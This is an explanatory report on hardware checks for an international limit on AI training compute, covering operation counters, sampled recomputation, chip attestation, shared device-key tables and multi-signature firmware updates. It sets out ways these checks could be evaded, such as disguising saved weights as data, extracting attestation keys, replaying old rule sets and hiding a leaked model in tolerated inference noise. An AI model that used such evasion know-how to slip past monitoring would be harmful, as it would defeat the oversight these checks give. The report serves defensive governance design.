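The correct answer is 3,000. The running total includes X's first 2,000 operations twice, once from X's own records and once from Y's message. In a real training run, two accelerators that kept exchanging results would double their totals each time, and after 30 exchanges the totals would be about a billion times too high. Keeping only the larger of two running totals would cause an undercount instead. If X and Y had done 2,000 and 1,000 operations separately before combining their results, the total would be 2,000 instead of 3,000.

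The logs are small. Each entry needs 16 bytes for the session identifier, 12 bytes for the count and one bit to mark the type of source. Twelve bytes can hold numbers up to about 8 × 10^28, well above the blocs' limit. A log of a million sources takes up roughly 30 megabytes, and one for a cluster of 20,000 accelerators takes up about 0.6 megabytes. Petrie and Aarne consider this insignificant next to the gigabytes that accelerators usually exchange. The log size would matter more for very small messages, but checkers in the middle of the network could summarise the counts of whole groups.

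Streaming creates a loophole if an accelerator keeps working while it sends a long stream of data, because the end of the stream may depend on operations that the log at the start did not include. To prevent this, the checker can add an allowance for those operations to its count in advance and stop the stream if the accelerator exceeds the allowance. It also has to hold back incoming data until the stream ends. The allowance makes the count slightly too high, but the error does not build up, because receivers take the maximum of the counts instead of adding them.

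When the company exports a finished model, the checkers attach a signed certificate with the full log. If the company later combines this model with another, entries that appear in both logs show which work the two models share.

The total is mostly an upper bound, because it includes everything that could have influenced the data, whether or not it did. The one exception is that it can miss work whose results nobody sent on, such as thousands of failed attempts at producing a good training example.

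The counter also does not distinguish between training a model and using it. A model certified at 9.9 × 10^25 operations is 10^24 operations short of the limit. A rack of 72 Rubin GPUs running at top speed would perform those remaining operations in under five days, even if it were only used to answer customers' questions. To avoid stopping permitted work, the rule set would have to detect whether the accelerators are changing the model's weights, which requires a classifier or a compute graph.

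### Earlier work disguised as data

A company could defeat the counter by disguising the results of earlier training as ordinary data. When a run approaches 10^26 operations, the company could save the model, restart the accelerators with their counts at zero, and load the saved weights under the label "training text". The checkers would see a new run with a large data file.

The checkers can therefore log the size and hash of everything that enters the cluster from outside. An auditor inspects the data separately, for example by tracing a random sample to its sources, and signs the hash if humans produced the data. The checkers accept only data with a signed hash. However, the auditor has to see the data, and may struggle to certify that text from the web was written by humans now that AI models write some of it.

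A compulsory delay requires less disclosure. The auditor only confirms that it received the hash at least three months ago. A public blockchain containing the hash could serve the same purpose. The company can still feed an old model into a new run, but it has to wait each time. To reach 10^27 operations under a limit of 10^26 per run, it would need ten runs with nine waits between them, or 27 months of waiting. (Petrie and Aarne say at least 30 months, which counts a wait for every run.) If each run takes a month on 20,000 accelerators, the whole project takes 37 months.

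A much shorter delay may be enough to stop a company from secretly combining simultaneous runs. Accelerators working on one model constantly exchange results, so delaying outside data by a few seconds could slow them severely. The interlock could impose this delay itself if it had a large enough buffer.

Delays of months would also hinder some honest work. In reinforcement learning, a model may learn from live exchanges with people or outside programs, which nobody can register three months ahead. The rule set could allow small amounts of unexplained data and keep a running total.

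### Recomputing a random sample

A declared compute graph is useful only if the accelerator performed the computation it describes. The checker can test this by repeating part of the work. Each number in the product of two matrices depends on only one row of the first matrix and one column of the second, so the checker can recalculate a few numbers without repeating the whole multiplication. Petrie and Aarne want the checker to be about as fast as one of the 192 processing blocks on a Blackwell GPU, though a slower one might be enough. At that speed, it could repeat at most about half a percent of the accelerator's work.

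Even a small sample can be strong evidence. Suppose that the company has misreported a fraction p of its records. A record chosen at random is correct with probability 1−p. If the checker chooses k records independently, all of them are correct with probability (1−p)^k, so it finds at least one false record with probability

1 − (1−p)^k.

If one record in a thousand is false, a checker who samples 3,200 records has about a 96% chance of catching the company. The total number of records doesn't matter as long as it is much larger than the sample. If a fraction p of the records is false, a 95% chance of detection takes about 3/p samples. The company must not be able to predict which records the checker will choose.

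Checking a random sample of records suits a limit on total operations, because a company has to falsify many records to gain much. Hiding a thousandth of a run of 10^26 operations gains it only 10^23 operations. If half of its records are false, ten samples have a 99.9% chance of catching it.

Sampling is much weaker against rare but important lies. Baker and colleagues describe a company that glues together parts of different training runs and presents them as one, so that only the joints are false. If there is one joint in 100,000 steps, checking 3,200 of them finds it about 3% of the time. The verifier therefore also needs constraints on the whole run, which could include requiring the model's performance to improve along the curve typical of AI training. Sampling also can't find work that the company never declared, which the verifier has to infer from power use or gaps in the declared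 schedule.

### Replaying computations that never quite repeat

All this assumes that repeating an honest computation gives the same result, which is often not true of AI. Computers round numbers after each step, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). GPUs add up thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the chip, the software and the number of requests they process together. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) points out that even an honest computation may not match bit for bit when repeated. A dishonest company could therefore blame false results on rounding.

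One solution is to measure how much honest results vary and allow for that variation. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) does this for language models, which choose each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random. If the verifier uses the same random seed as the company, more than 98% of the tokens match exactly. The verifier can use the remaining differences to judge whether the company ran the model it promised. With 300 tokens of output and a false-positive rate of 1%, the method almost perfectly detected a model compressed to 4-bit numbers. Detecting smaller changes took several thousand tokens. For one of the three models, the method could not reliably detect a slight increase in randomness when the honest results came from two different types of GPU.

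Any tolerance lets a company hide messages in its choice among the answers that the verifier would accept. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that these messages could carry about 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs at full capacity could leak about 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days.

Checks on inference may not need a tolerance at all. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that repeated runs gave bit-for-bit identical results when the GPU type, the software, the model, the division of work among GPUs and the number of simultaneous requests stayed the same. The only exceptions came from a few routines that add numbers in an unpredictable order. Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and imitates the rounding of several Nvidia GPUs. In a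 test of one part of a small language model, all 71 million intermediate values matched those from the GPU.

A verifier could therefore check inference without owning any GPUs. Cankaya calculates that checking 3,200 answers a day from a large model would take the raw computing power of about three server processors, and at least ten times that once the program has to imitate the GPUs' rounding.

Training matters more for the blocs' limit, but Cankaya's experiments did not cover it. Training uses more of the routines that add numbers in an unpredictable order, although developers can replace them with predictable ones. There is also no single correct model to compare with, because runs with different random starting values produce different, equally valid models, as *SciCheck* (2026) explains. But a few training steps can be reproduced, apart from small rounding differences, if the starting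 point and data are recorded.

The practical approach is to divide a run into short intervals. In *OVIG* (2026), the company commits to the state of the model at the end of each interval, and a verifier repeats selected intervals to check that they lead from one state to the next. Longer intervals mean fewer states to store, but they make the check coarser and allow rounding errors to build up, as the experiments in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) show. In that paper's inference experiments, calculating with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers reduced the error by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. Higher precision makes tampering easier to detect but slows the calculation, so a company would be unlikely to choose it for a whole frontier run.

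### What a checker cannot decide

Even a checker with perfect information could not answer every question about a program in advance. The best-known example is the halting problem: no method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever finish. Rice's theorem extends this to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. For instance, no method can always decide correctly whether a program will ever produce a certain kind of output.

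A fixed limit on operations is a milder case, because running a program and counting always shows whether it exceeds 10^26 operations. However, there is no general method that is much faster. A training program that continues until the model passes a test may stop after a day or after a year. Dynamic logging avoids having to predict this by recording the operations the accelerator performs and stopping the run at the limit. Restricted frameworks and static declarations avoid the problem by admitting only programs simple enough to analyse. Petrie and Aarne are unsure how much Rice's theorem matters for AI workloads, which mostly consist of a limited number of standard operations on large blocks of data.

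Harmful uses are a more practical difficulty, because the computation does not reveal a user's intentions. A checker might detect that a company is using reinforcement learning, or measure how long a model reasons before it answers, but it could not determine what somebody will do with the answer. A user can also split a dangerous task into harmless-looking questions and send them to different machines. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect enforcement on the chip to block only some forms of malicious use.

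### Limits that age

A checker can apply the limit of 10^26 operations perfectly and still fail to do what the blocs wanted. They chose the number because they expected models trained with fewer operations to be less dangerous, but better training methods make that expectation less reliable. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, in many cases considerably fewer. Some of these models advanced the frontier, and the blocs' agreement would have allowed Anthropic to train them without asking anyone.

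*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of about six each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 next year and 2.8 × 10^24 the year after. When the blocs lower their limit to 10^25 after a year, they make up for about 15 months of progress, so they would have to lower it again soon afterwards.

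Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone would miss some capable models, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. He also said that the company has recommended 10^25 for regulation since June 2026.

It is debatable how bad this is for agreements about computing power. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls it really bad news because small, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough for dangerous models. Vladimir Nesov replies that a claim about "most" of the models leaves room for the strongest ones to have used more than 10^26 operations. Nesov guesses that a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.0 would take about 10^26 operations even with the newest methods. If that is right, the blocs' limit remains meaningful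 for now, but with little margin.

Thresholds can also become too strict. A law that requires developers to report their largest models is meant to cover only a few models, but more and more models pass a fixed threshold as computing power gets cheaper. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to either raise the threshold or cope with a large number of models. A reporting threshold may therefore have to rise while a limit on dangerous abilities has to fall. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using such thresholds only as a first filter to find models that deserve closer examination, and updating them as the technology changes.

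Updatable firmware makes it easy to change the number, but another measure might work better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its developers train it for particular tasks. Kaplan objects that later reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. The comparison in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* supports the objection. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on an index of abilities, against 149 for o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

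Kaplan prefers a combination of measures, including tests of finished models and outside auditors working inside the companies. A checker could help with the tests. Petrie and Aarne say it might one day verify that a model was properly evaluated, so it could confirm that a company ran an agreed test on the model with a particular hash. The blocs would still have to agree on the test and on the score at which a model counts as too dangerous.

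## How a chip proves which firmware and rules it is running

The checker's count of operations is unreliable if the company can change the program that counts them. Before blocs A and C accept a certificate from bloc B, they need evidence that a genuine checker issued it while running the agreed firmware and the current rule set. Attestation provides this evidence, using records that the chip starts keeping when it powers on.

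### Secure boot and measured boot

Secure boot stops a device from running firmware that lacks a valid signature, but it doesn't show outsiders which firmware the device accepted. After the blocs lower their limit from 10^26 to 10^25 operations, the old and new rule sets both still carry valid signatures. A checker that has never installed the new rules can keep running the old ones.

Measured boot adds a record of each layer of firmware. Before a layer starts, the layer below it computes the new layer's hash (the "measurement") and stores it where the new layer cannot change it. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, gives the example of a device whose fixed code measures the bootloader, which then measures the core of the operating system.

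A device with only measured boot would start tampered firmware and correctly record its hash. A and C could then reject its certificates, but that wouldn't stop the forbidden run. Enforcement therefore requires secure boot, and outsiders need measured boot to find out which permitted version is running.

The record also has to be tied to a key, or tampered firmware could simply sign the hash of the genuine version. A standard named DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine) solves this by making the key depend on the firmware. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the specification of an open-source root of trust for data-centre chips, applies it in layers. The chip starts with a secret of its own and combines it with each measurement in turn, using HMAC, a standard way to hash data together with a secret:

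first secret = HMAC(device secret, hash of first firmware and security state)

second secret = HMAC(first secret, hash of second firmware)

Each layer derives a signing key from its own secret and cannot access the secret of the layer below. The lower layer signs a certificate that links the new key to the new layer's hash. If the company alters a single bit of the firmware, the chip derives a different secret and therefore a different key. The "security state" covers settings such as debugging access, which can expose the chip's internals. The DICE standard deliberately leaves many details open, and Google's *Open Profile for DICE* fills in some of them, including the cryptographic methods and the interaction with secure boot.

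### One attestation, step by step

Birkholz and colleagues define a set of roles that different attestation systems have in common. In the blocs' case, an exchange could go like this:

1. Bloc A runs a verifier, a program that judges evidence. The verifier generates a random number that it has never used before and sends it to a checker in bloc B.
2. The checker, in the role of attester, assembles its evidence: the random number, the hashes of its firmware, the version and hash of its rule set, and its state, such as whether debugging is off and the casing is intact. It signs all of this with its attestation key.
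3. The verifier checks the signature and follows a chain of certificates from the attestation key to a root key that it already trusts. Through this chain an endorser, usually the manufacturer, vouches for the device.
4. The verifier asks whether anyone has revoked one of the certificates, for example because a key has leaked.
5. It compares the hashes with reference values, the known hashes of approved firmware and rule sets.
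6. It applies its policy, such as "accept only the rule set with the limit of 10^25", and signs a result. The relying party, here bloc A's government, uses the result to decide whether to believe the checker's certificates.

The random number prevents the company from recording a good answer and sending it again after replacing the firmware, because it proves that the device signed the evidence after Bloc A chose the number. The measurements may be much older, since the device usually takes them at startup, and the device's state may change a moment after it answers. Bloc A therefore has to repeat the request at intervals.

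A and C could share one verifier. B would submit its evidence to that verifier and show both of them the signed result, as a traveller shows a passport. A and C would see less of the evidence, but they would have to trust whoever runs the verifier. Rival states would probably want to judge the evidence themselves.

A large site could also collect its chips' signed evidence before sending it. Birkholz and colleagues describe devices made of many parts, in which one part, the lead attester, gathers the others' signed evidence and passes it on with a description of the whole device. A rack of 72 GPUs could use this arrangement.

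The parts of a server need a common protocol for such requests, and many use SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model). According to Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, SPDM 1.1 works on three generations of the company's ConnectX network cards, on BlueField-3 and on the NVLink 6 switch. The IETF is also developing CoRIM, a common format for reference values. It was still a draft in early 2026, when the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* listed version 10. Nvidia uses version 6 for its network devices, according to its *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*. With a shared format, each bloc could publish reference values that the others' verifiers can read.

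### Open designs for the root of trust

All these steps depend on the lowest layer of the checker, which rival states would want to inspect. Petrie and Aarne suggest starting from an open-source root of trust, and Ansari names OpenTitan and Caliptra as the candidates.

Caliptra is a block that chip designers can build into processors, GPUs, network cards and drives. Its circuit design and firmware are public. Microsoft, which founded the project in 2022 with AMD, Google and Nvidia, says the complete subsystem has 1,640,145 logic gates. At about four transistors per gate, that would be less than 0.01% of the 80 billion transistors in an H100.

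Revision 2.1 of the specification already has two features that the blocs would want. The firmware needs signatures from both the chip's vendor and its owner, and the device attests which owner key it uses. Each certificate also carries a conventional signature and an ML-DSA signature, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Petrie and Aarne want such protection for the checker too.

Still, Caliptra would not be enough by itself. In its simpler mode, it stores measurements that the rest of the chip supplies. The specification lists manipulated measurements from the chip as a threat but gives no countermeasure. It also excludes attacks that involve opening the chip's package. Other blocs could inspect the design and contribute to it, but they could not outvote the four American founding companies, which decide major technical questions by a three-quarters vote, according to CHIPS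 Alliance (2025).

### How Nvidia's attestation works today

The most important existing system for AI chips is Nvidia's. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs how it works on the H100 from intercepted messages between the GPU and its driver and from patents. Several small processors inside the GPU start one after another, and each verifies the firmware of the next. On some boards, a separate security chip starts the sequence.

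To attest the GPU, a verifier obtains a chain of five certificates from the attestation key to Nvidia's root. It uses its own copy of the root certificate, so a compromised driver cannot substitute another. It then checks with an Nvidia server whether any of the certificates has been revoked. If none has, it requests a signed report with 64 measurement records, downloads the corresponding reference values and compares the two. The user can release the GPU for confidential work only after the check succeeds.

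A full check needs a report from the CPU as well as the GPU, because the program that controls the GPU runs on the CPU, inside a protected virtual machine (a kind of trusted execution environment). Asad and Grunseid describe a combined check on a B200 server that uses reports from the Intel CPU and the Nvidia GPU.

| Part of the check | Who provides it |
|---|---|
| GPU keys and certificates | Nvidia |
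| Signature on the GPU's firmware | Nvidia |
| Reference values | Nvidia, which signs every file |
| List of revoked certificates | Nvidia |
| Attestation of the CPU | Intel or AMD |
| Final comparison | Nvidia's cloud service or software at the customer's site |

Customers can choose where the comparison takes place. Nvidia's *Integration Options* rates its cloud service highest for security and lowest for local control. Customers can instead run the comparison on their own machine, but Nvidia's *Attestation using Local Verifier* shows that the machine still gets the reference values and revocation status from Nvidia. For isolated sites, Nvidia offers Trust Outpost, which stores copies of both on the premises. Customers need an agreement with Nvidia to use it, according to Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation*. Intel runs a separate verification service, but as Intel describes it, Nvidia's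 service still verifies the GPU.

Nvidia therefore controls the result even when someone else does the comparing. It could certify a key that belongs to no real GPU, publish reference values for a special version of the firmware, or revoke a rival's devices. If Nvidia's home country were bloc A, its government might order the company to do any of these things, and B and C would have no independent way to check. Nvidia also collects IP addresses and the unique identity of each GPU when its cloud service is used, according to its privacy notice.

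Outsiders can't easily make up for this by studying the chip. Gu and colleagues had to rely on a forum post by an Nvidia engineer for the order in which the processors start. They also tried to read about four million positions in the H100's control registers from outside. In confidential mode, 1,042 still returned values, but Nvidia has not published what most of its registers do.

The system was also built for a different purpose. Nvidia's list of measured components includes the GPU's hardware settings, firmware and driver code. These measurements can assure a customer that a rented GPU is genuine and correctly configured, but they do not show how many operations were used to train a model. The blocs would need to add the rule set and the checker's own firmware to the measurements.

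### Tables of device keys from several parties

Petrie and Aarne propose a simple way to avoid depending on one company for device keys. Each party that monitors the manufacture of the checkers publishes its own table of the checkers' public keys, and anyone can compare the tables.

In the example, observers from A, B and C would all be at the factory. When a new checker first outputs its public key, each observer records the key and the device's serial number in a table. A verifier later accepts a signature only if the key appears in all three tables. If A has invented a device to forge evidence, the device's key will be missing from B's and C's tables. If two tables give different keys for the same serial number, someone has made a mistake or tampered with the process, and the blocs can investigate before they rely on the device.

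The tables would be small. Each entry needs only a 16-byte serial number and a 32-byte hash of the public key, so a table of 20 million chips, roughly the world's current stock of frontier AI chips, would take up about one gigabyte.

In the IETF architecture, a verifier can use a database of public keys instead of certificates. Birkholz and colleagues point out that the verifier then trusts only particular devices, whereas trusting a manufacturer's root key means trusting every device the manufacturer certifies, including any it certifies later. Certificates are easier to manage for large numbers of devices, so the blocs could use both and reject any certified device that is missing from the database.

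The blocs could treat reference values the same way. If the checker's firmware is open source and always compiles to exactly the same file, each bloc can compile it and publish the hash, so nobody has to trust the manufacturer about which hash is correct.

Revocation is harder to share. Suppose bloc A claims that someone has stolen the keys of 5,000 checkers in bloc B, and B denies it. For verification, A can stop trusting those devices, and C can decide for itself. But checkers also use key tables to decide which other checkers they may exchange data with. If A alone could remove entries from that working table, it could break up B's clusters, so changes to the table would need the same kind of joint approval as changes to the rules.

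Comparing the tables also can't reveal anything that all the observers missed. If a factory secretly kept a copy of each private key, the three tables would still agree. The observers therefore have to watch how the keys are created as well as record the public keys.

### What attestation cannot show

A matching hash proves that the checker started the approved file, but not that the file is correct. If a programming error makes the checker ignore operations with 4-bit numbers, every device will still pass attestation while producing wrong counts. An attacker may also exploit an error in firmware that is already running. The startup measurements would stay the same, because the file on the device hasn't changed.

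Attestation is also silent about undeclared chips. Bloc B could obtain perfect results for its registered accelerators while it trains a model on others.

A verifier may even be wrong about which machine it is connected to. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reports a finding by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden that an attacker could redirect connections meant for an attested server to a compromised machine. The client checks the genuine server but sends its data to the compromised one. Sardar tested seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affected real products, including Meta's system for private AI processing in WhatsApp.

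Individual device keys would reduce this danger for the blocs, who could require the checker to sign each certificate with the key it has just attested and could ignore anything else that arrives over the connection. The blocs would then know which checker issued the certificate, but they would need separate evidence of that checker's location.

### Extracted keys

Anyone who copies a device's attestation key can sign anything as that device, so the whole exchange fails. In October 2025, researchers showed that such keys can be copied from current servers. The Hacker News (2025) reports that they extracted secret keys from systems protected by Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. Some of the keys came from fully updated machines that the manufacturers' attestation services still rated as trustworthy. The attack requires physical access to the server.

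The keys belonged to the CPUs, but their theft also compromised attestation for Nvidia's GPUs, which relies on the CPU's protected virtual machine. With a stolen CPU key, an attacker could run AI workloads without any protection and still pass the GPU check. The attacker could also forge training records that depend on the same CPU features, such as those of the software checkers.

SecurityWeek reports that Intel and AMD published advisories and said their products are not designed to resist attacks that require physical access. That limit is reasonable for a cloud customer who trusts the data centre's guards, but it is a problem for the blocs, because the party they want to check owns the building and can open the servers at any time.

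A checker with its own key inside a secure enclosure would not depend on the CPU in this way, though a state might still extract the key. To evade enforcement, B would have to defeat the checker on every accelerator it wants to use, but a single stolen key might be enough to undermine verification, because B could use it to sign a false certificate for a model trained on thousands of undeclared chips.

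The blocs could make this harder by checking whether the certificate is plausible. One H100 running at top speed for a year performs about 6 × 10^22 operations, so a certificate for a model that took 5 × 10^25 would have to list many hundreds of accelerators. A verifier could query a random sample of their checkers to confirm the counts, and B would then need the keys of most of the checkers it listed. Inspectors could also look for a key that appears in two places at once. When they find a stolen key, they can remove that device from the tables without affecting the rest.

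### Air-gapped data centres

A developer with valuable models may want to keep its data centre disconnected from all outside networks. The exchange described above needs only a short message in each direction, so an inspector could carry the random number in on a memory stick. The inspector could then take the signed answer out on the stick, after the developer has confirmed that it contains nothing else.

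If the site has a data diode that lets information in but not out, the blocs could use what Birkholz and colleagues call epoch IDs. A distributor regularly broadcasts a new identifier to devices and verifiers, for example once a day. Each checker adds the latest identifier to its statements and stores them until the next inspection. The inspector can then tell that a statement containing Tuesday's identifier was made no earlier than Tuesday. Updated key tables and revocation lists could come in over the same link.

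An operator that controls the link can exploit a weakness in this method to make new statements look old. If it withholds every identifier after Tuesday's, the checker will still be using Tuesday's three weeks later. An inspector who finds a gap can treat it as suspicious, but can't tell from the identifiers alone what happened in between. A trustworthy clock inside the checker would date the statements directly. Many of today's protected environments don't have one, but Petrie and Aarne include it in their requirements.

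### What a "rule met" certificate reveals

Petrie and Aarne let the owner decide whether to show anyone the checker's certificate that a rule was met. The shortest such certificate would contain the model's hash, the version of the rule set, the date and the checker's signature. Nobody can reconstruct the model from the hash, but if the company later publishes the model or someone steals it, anyone with a copy can match it to the certificate.

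The certificate for a limit on operations could reveal much more. If it includes the full log, with a separate count for each accelerator, A and C learn how large B's cluster was and how evenly it shared the work. For use outside the data centre, the checker could keep the log and certify only that the total is below the limit.

Even these short certificates reveal more when combined. A certificate for the limit of 10^26 and a refusal for 10^25 show that the model's total is between the two. If the company could be made to test the same model against many limits, the answers would reveal the total almost exactly. The number and dates of the certificates also show how often a company finishes a model.

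The attestation that accompanies a certificate also discloses technical details. Birkholz and colleagues warn that attackers can target their attacks better if they know a device runs a weak version of its firmware. A device can ask the verifier to attest itself before the device sends anything sensitive. It could also use anonymous attestation, which proves that a signature came from one of a large group of genuine devices without showing which one. That would hide the size and make-up of B's clusters, but make it harder for inspectors to trace a false certificate to the device whose key was stolen.

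## Accepting an update signed by several parties

When the blocs lower their limit to 10^25 operations, every checker has to decide for itself whether the new rule set is genuine. It may have no network connection, and the company that delivers the file may prefer the old limit. The update would travel like this:

1. Engineers publish the source code of the new rule set and the exact versions of the tools that turn it into a file the checker can run.
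2. Each bloc builds the file on its own machines and compares its hash with the others' hashes.
3. Each bloc that agrees signs a manifest, a short document that describes the update.
4. The blocs enter the manifest in a public log.
5. Data-centre operators fetch the files and bring them to the checkers over a network, through a data diode or on a memory stick.
6. Each checker tests the signatures and everything else in the manifest.
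7. If the update passes, the checker installs it, restarts and attests the new version.

### Rebuilding the file

People can review source code, but the checker runs machine code, which is very hard to read. A reproducible build lets them check that the machine code came from the source code they reviewed, because the same source code and tools always produce the same file, bit for bit. Ordinary builds often produce different files, because compilers and packaging tools may insert the time or a folder name, or process files in a varying order. Engineers have to remove all such differences. If A, B and C then each build the file and get the same hash, nobody can have changed it by tampering with one bloc's build machine.

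A bloc that signs without rebuilding the firmware adds little security. In August 2008, an attacker broke into a system that the Linux company Red Hat used for signing and got it to sign malicious versions of OpenSSH, a program for remote login. Red Hat believed that the key had stayed safe in custom hardware. In *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems*, Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues (2010) treat this as equivalent to theft of the key, since an attacker who can get any file signed doesn't need the key.

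Rebuilding cannot reveal a flaw in the source code, and if all three blocs use the same corrupted compiler, they all produce the same corrupted file. To test the compiler, a bloc can build the compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, then use the result to build the same source code again. The final file should be identical to the compiler the blocs already use. A tool named in-toto verifies that an authorised party carried out each step of the supply chain, as *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) explains.

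### The k-of-n check and its gaps

Petrie and Aarne give a short algorithm for the checker's decision:

1. Compute the SHA-256 hash of the firmware file.
2. Take the first signature and the name of its supposed signer. Skip it if the name isn't on the list of approvers or has already counted.
3. Test the signature with the public key listed under that name. If it is valid, count the name.
4. Accept the file as soon as k names have counted. Otherwise go on to the next signature, and reject the file if none are left.

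The table applies this algorithm to several cases, with A, B and C as approvers and k = 2.

| What the checker receives | Result | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Valid signatures from A and B | Accepted | Yes |
| Two valid signatures from A | Rejected | Yes |
| A forged signature in A's name, then valid ones from A and B | Accepted | Yes |
| Two signatures from one key that the list contains under two names | Accepted | No |
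| Last year's rule set with its original signatures | Accepted | No |
| A test version that A and B signed for a single laboratory device | Accepted | No |
| A's signature from a proposal it has since abandoned, and a new one from B | Accepted | No |

Programmers have got the second case wrong, even though it looks trivial. The reference software for The Update Framework, a widely used design for secure updates, once counted every signature from the same key separately, so anyone with one valid key could reach the threshold alone. OSV's *Incorrect threshold signature computation in TUF* (2020) rates the error's severity 9.8 out of 10. The vulnerability database RustSec lists the same error in tough, a separate library that Amazon's cloud division maintains. To handle the fourth case as well, the checker should count keys instead of names.

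The last three cases fail because the blocs sign only the file's hash, which identifies the file but doesn't include its version, the devices it is for or how long the approval lasts. Petrie and Aarne present the algorithm as pseudocode that designers can extend, and they describe protection against old versions elsewhere in their report.

A bare hash also doesn't show what the signer was approving. For the three-month delay on training data described earlier, an auditor signs hashes of files it has never seen. If blocs A and B used the same keys for this service and for updates, a company could send both the hash of firmware that counts nothing. Three months later it would have two valid signatures, and its checkers would install the file.

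### A manifest for the checker

Signers usually solve this by signing a manifest that contains the hash and the other facts. IETF's *A Manifest Information Model for Firmware Updates* lists the information that a manifest needs for small connected devices and justifies each item by a threat or a practical need. The table adapts this model to the blocs by adding the purpose, the approver list and the type of change.

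| Field | Example | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | "Update for AI checkers" | Reuse of a signature that a bloc gave for something else |
| Sequence number | 8 | Return to an older rule set |
| Target | Maker and model of the checker | Installation on the wrong or on non-test devices |
| Files | Hash and length of the firmware and of the rule set | Altered files, and new rules combined with old firmware |
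| Predecessor | Firmware 5 or later | Installation on firmware that cannot handle the new rules |
| Approver list | Hash of list 1 | Approval under an outdated list |
| Type of change | New value for the limit | Approval of a major change by too few blocs |
| Install-by date | 1 March | Use of approvals that a bloc gave long ago |

The manifest could also set an update lifetime, after which the installed firmware expires.

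*A Firmware Manifest Information Model* (IETF, 2021), an earlier draft of the same document, allows the sequence number to be the time of signing. This saves the signers from coordinating their numbering. *CBOR-based SUIT Manifest* (Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2026) describes a compact file format for manifests. The version cited here is the 37th draft, dated June 2026. The IESG, the IETF's steering group, had already approved the 33rd as a proposed standard. The blocs could use this format and add their own fields.

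Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring different numbers of signatures for different types of update. A supermajority might have to approve new firmware, while fewer signatures would be enough to change a number within an agreed range. The checker would then have to confirm that each update is of the declared type, because someone could otherwise label new firmware as a number change to get it accepted with fewer signatures.

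With these fields, a checker could proceed as follows:

1. Read the manifest only up to a fixed maximum size, so that an endless file cannot fill the memory.
2. Compare the approver list that comes with the manifest to the stored hash of the current list.
3. Read the purpose and the type of change, look up k for that type, and count the valid signatures on the whole manifest, one per key.
4. Confirm that the target matches this device.
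5. Confirm that the sequence number is higher than the stored one and that the installed firmware is a permitted predecessor.
6. Compare the install-by date with the protected clock.
7. Load the files into spare storage, up to the lengths in the manifest, and compare their hashes. Confirm that they change only what the declared type allows.
8. Restart with the new files. If they work, raise the stored sequence number and attest the new version.

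The checker verifies the signatures early because, until it does, any other field could be forged. If a step fails, the checker keeps running its current firmware and can try again later.

Step 8 prevents rollback. If the checker raised the stored number before the restart, a faulty update could leave no firmware that is allowed to run. If it raised the number long after the restart, the owner could return to the old rules in the meantime. The new firmware should therefore keep the accelerator idle until the number has changed. After that, the checker will reject the old file even though its signatures are still valid. To restore the old rules, the blocs have to sign them again with a higher sequence number.

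Designers also have to choose where to store the number. Some chips use fuses, which can't be restored once blown, so the number can only go up. But a chip with 64 fuses for this purpose can accept only 64 updates, or 16 years of quarterly ones. Rewritable secure memory has no such limit, but it needs protection against an owner restoring an earlier copy.

### What The Update Framework adds

The k-of-n check protects the blocs if fewer than k keys are stolen. The Update Framework (TUF) also limits the damage if k or more are stolen. Samuel and colleagues designed it after finding that one stolen trusted key was enough to defeat the security of most update systems. Fedora, a Linux project, had a break-in in the same month as Red Hat. It then replaced its key by sending out a package signed with the old key, which the attacker might have had.

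An update system has to protect three kinds of information, according to Samuel and colleagues: the content of the update, whether it is the latest, and which files belong together. The corresponding attacks are malicious software, a freeze (in which the device keeps receiving an old answer and never learns of the update) and a mixture of files that were never meant to run together. TUF assigns these responsibilities to four roles with separate keys:

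- The root role lists the keys of all roles, including its own. It signs very rarely, so its keys can stay offline.
- The targets role signs the hashes and sizes of the files to install.
- The snapshot role, originally called "release", signs a list of which versions belong together.
- The timestamp role frequently signs a short statement that identifies the latest snapshot. It expires quickly, so a device that stops receiving new ones can tell that something is wrong.

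Each role can require several signatures. The timestamp key is the easiest to steal because it stays on a connected server, but a thief can use it only to hide updates, and only until other signed files expire. With the snapshot keys as well, the thief can also combine files that were never released together. To install malicious software, an attacker needs the timestamp, snapshot and targets keys, or enough root keys to replace all the others.

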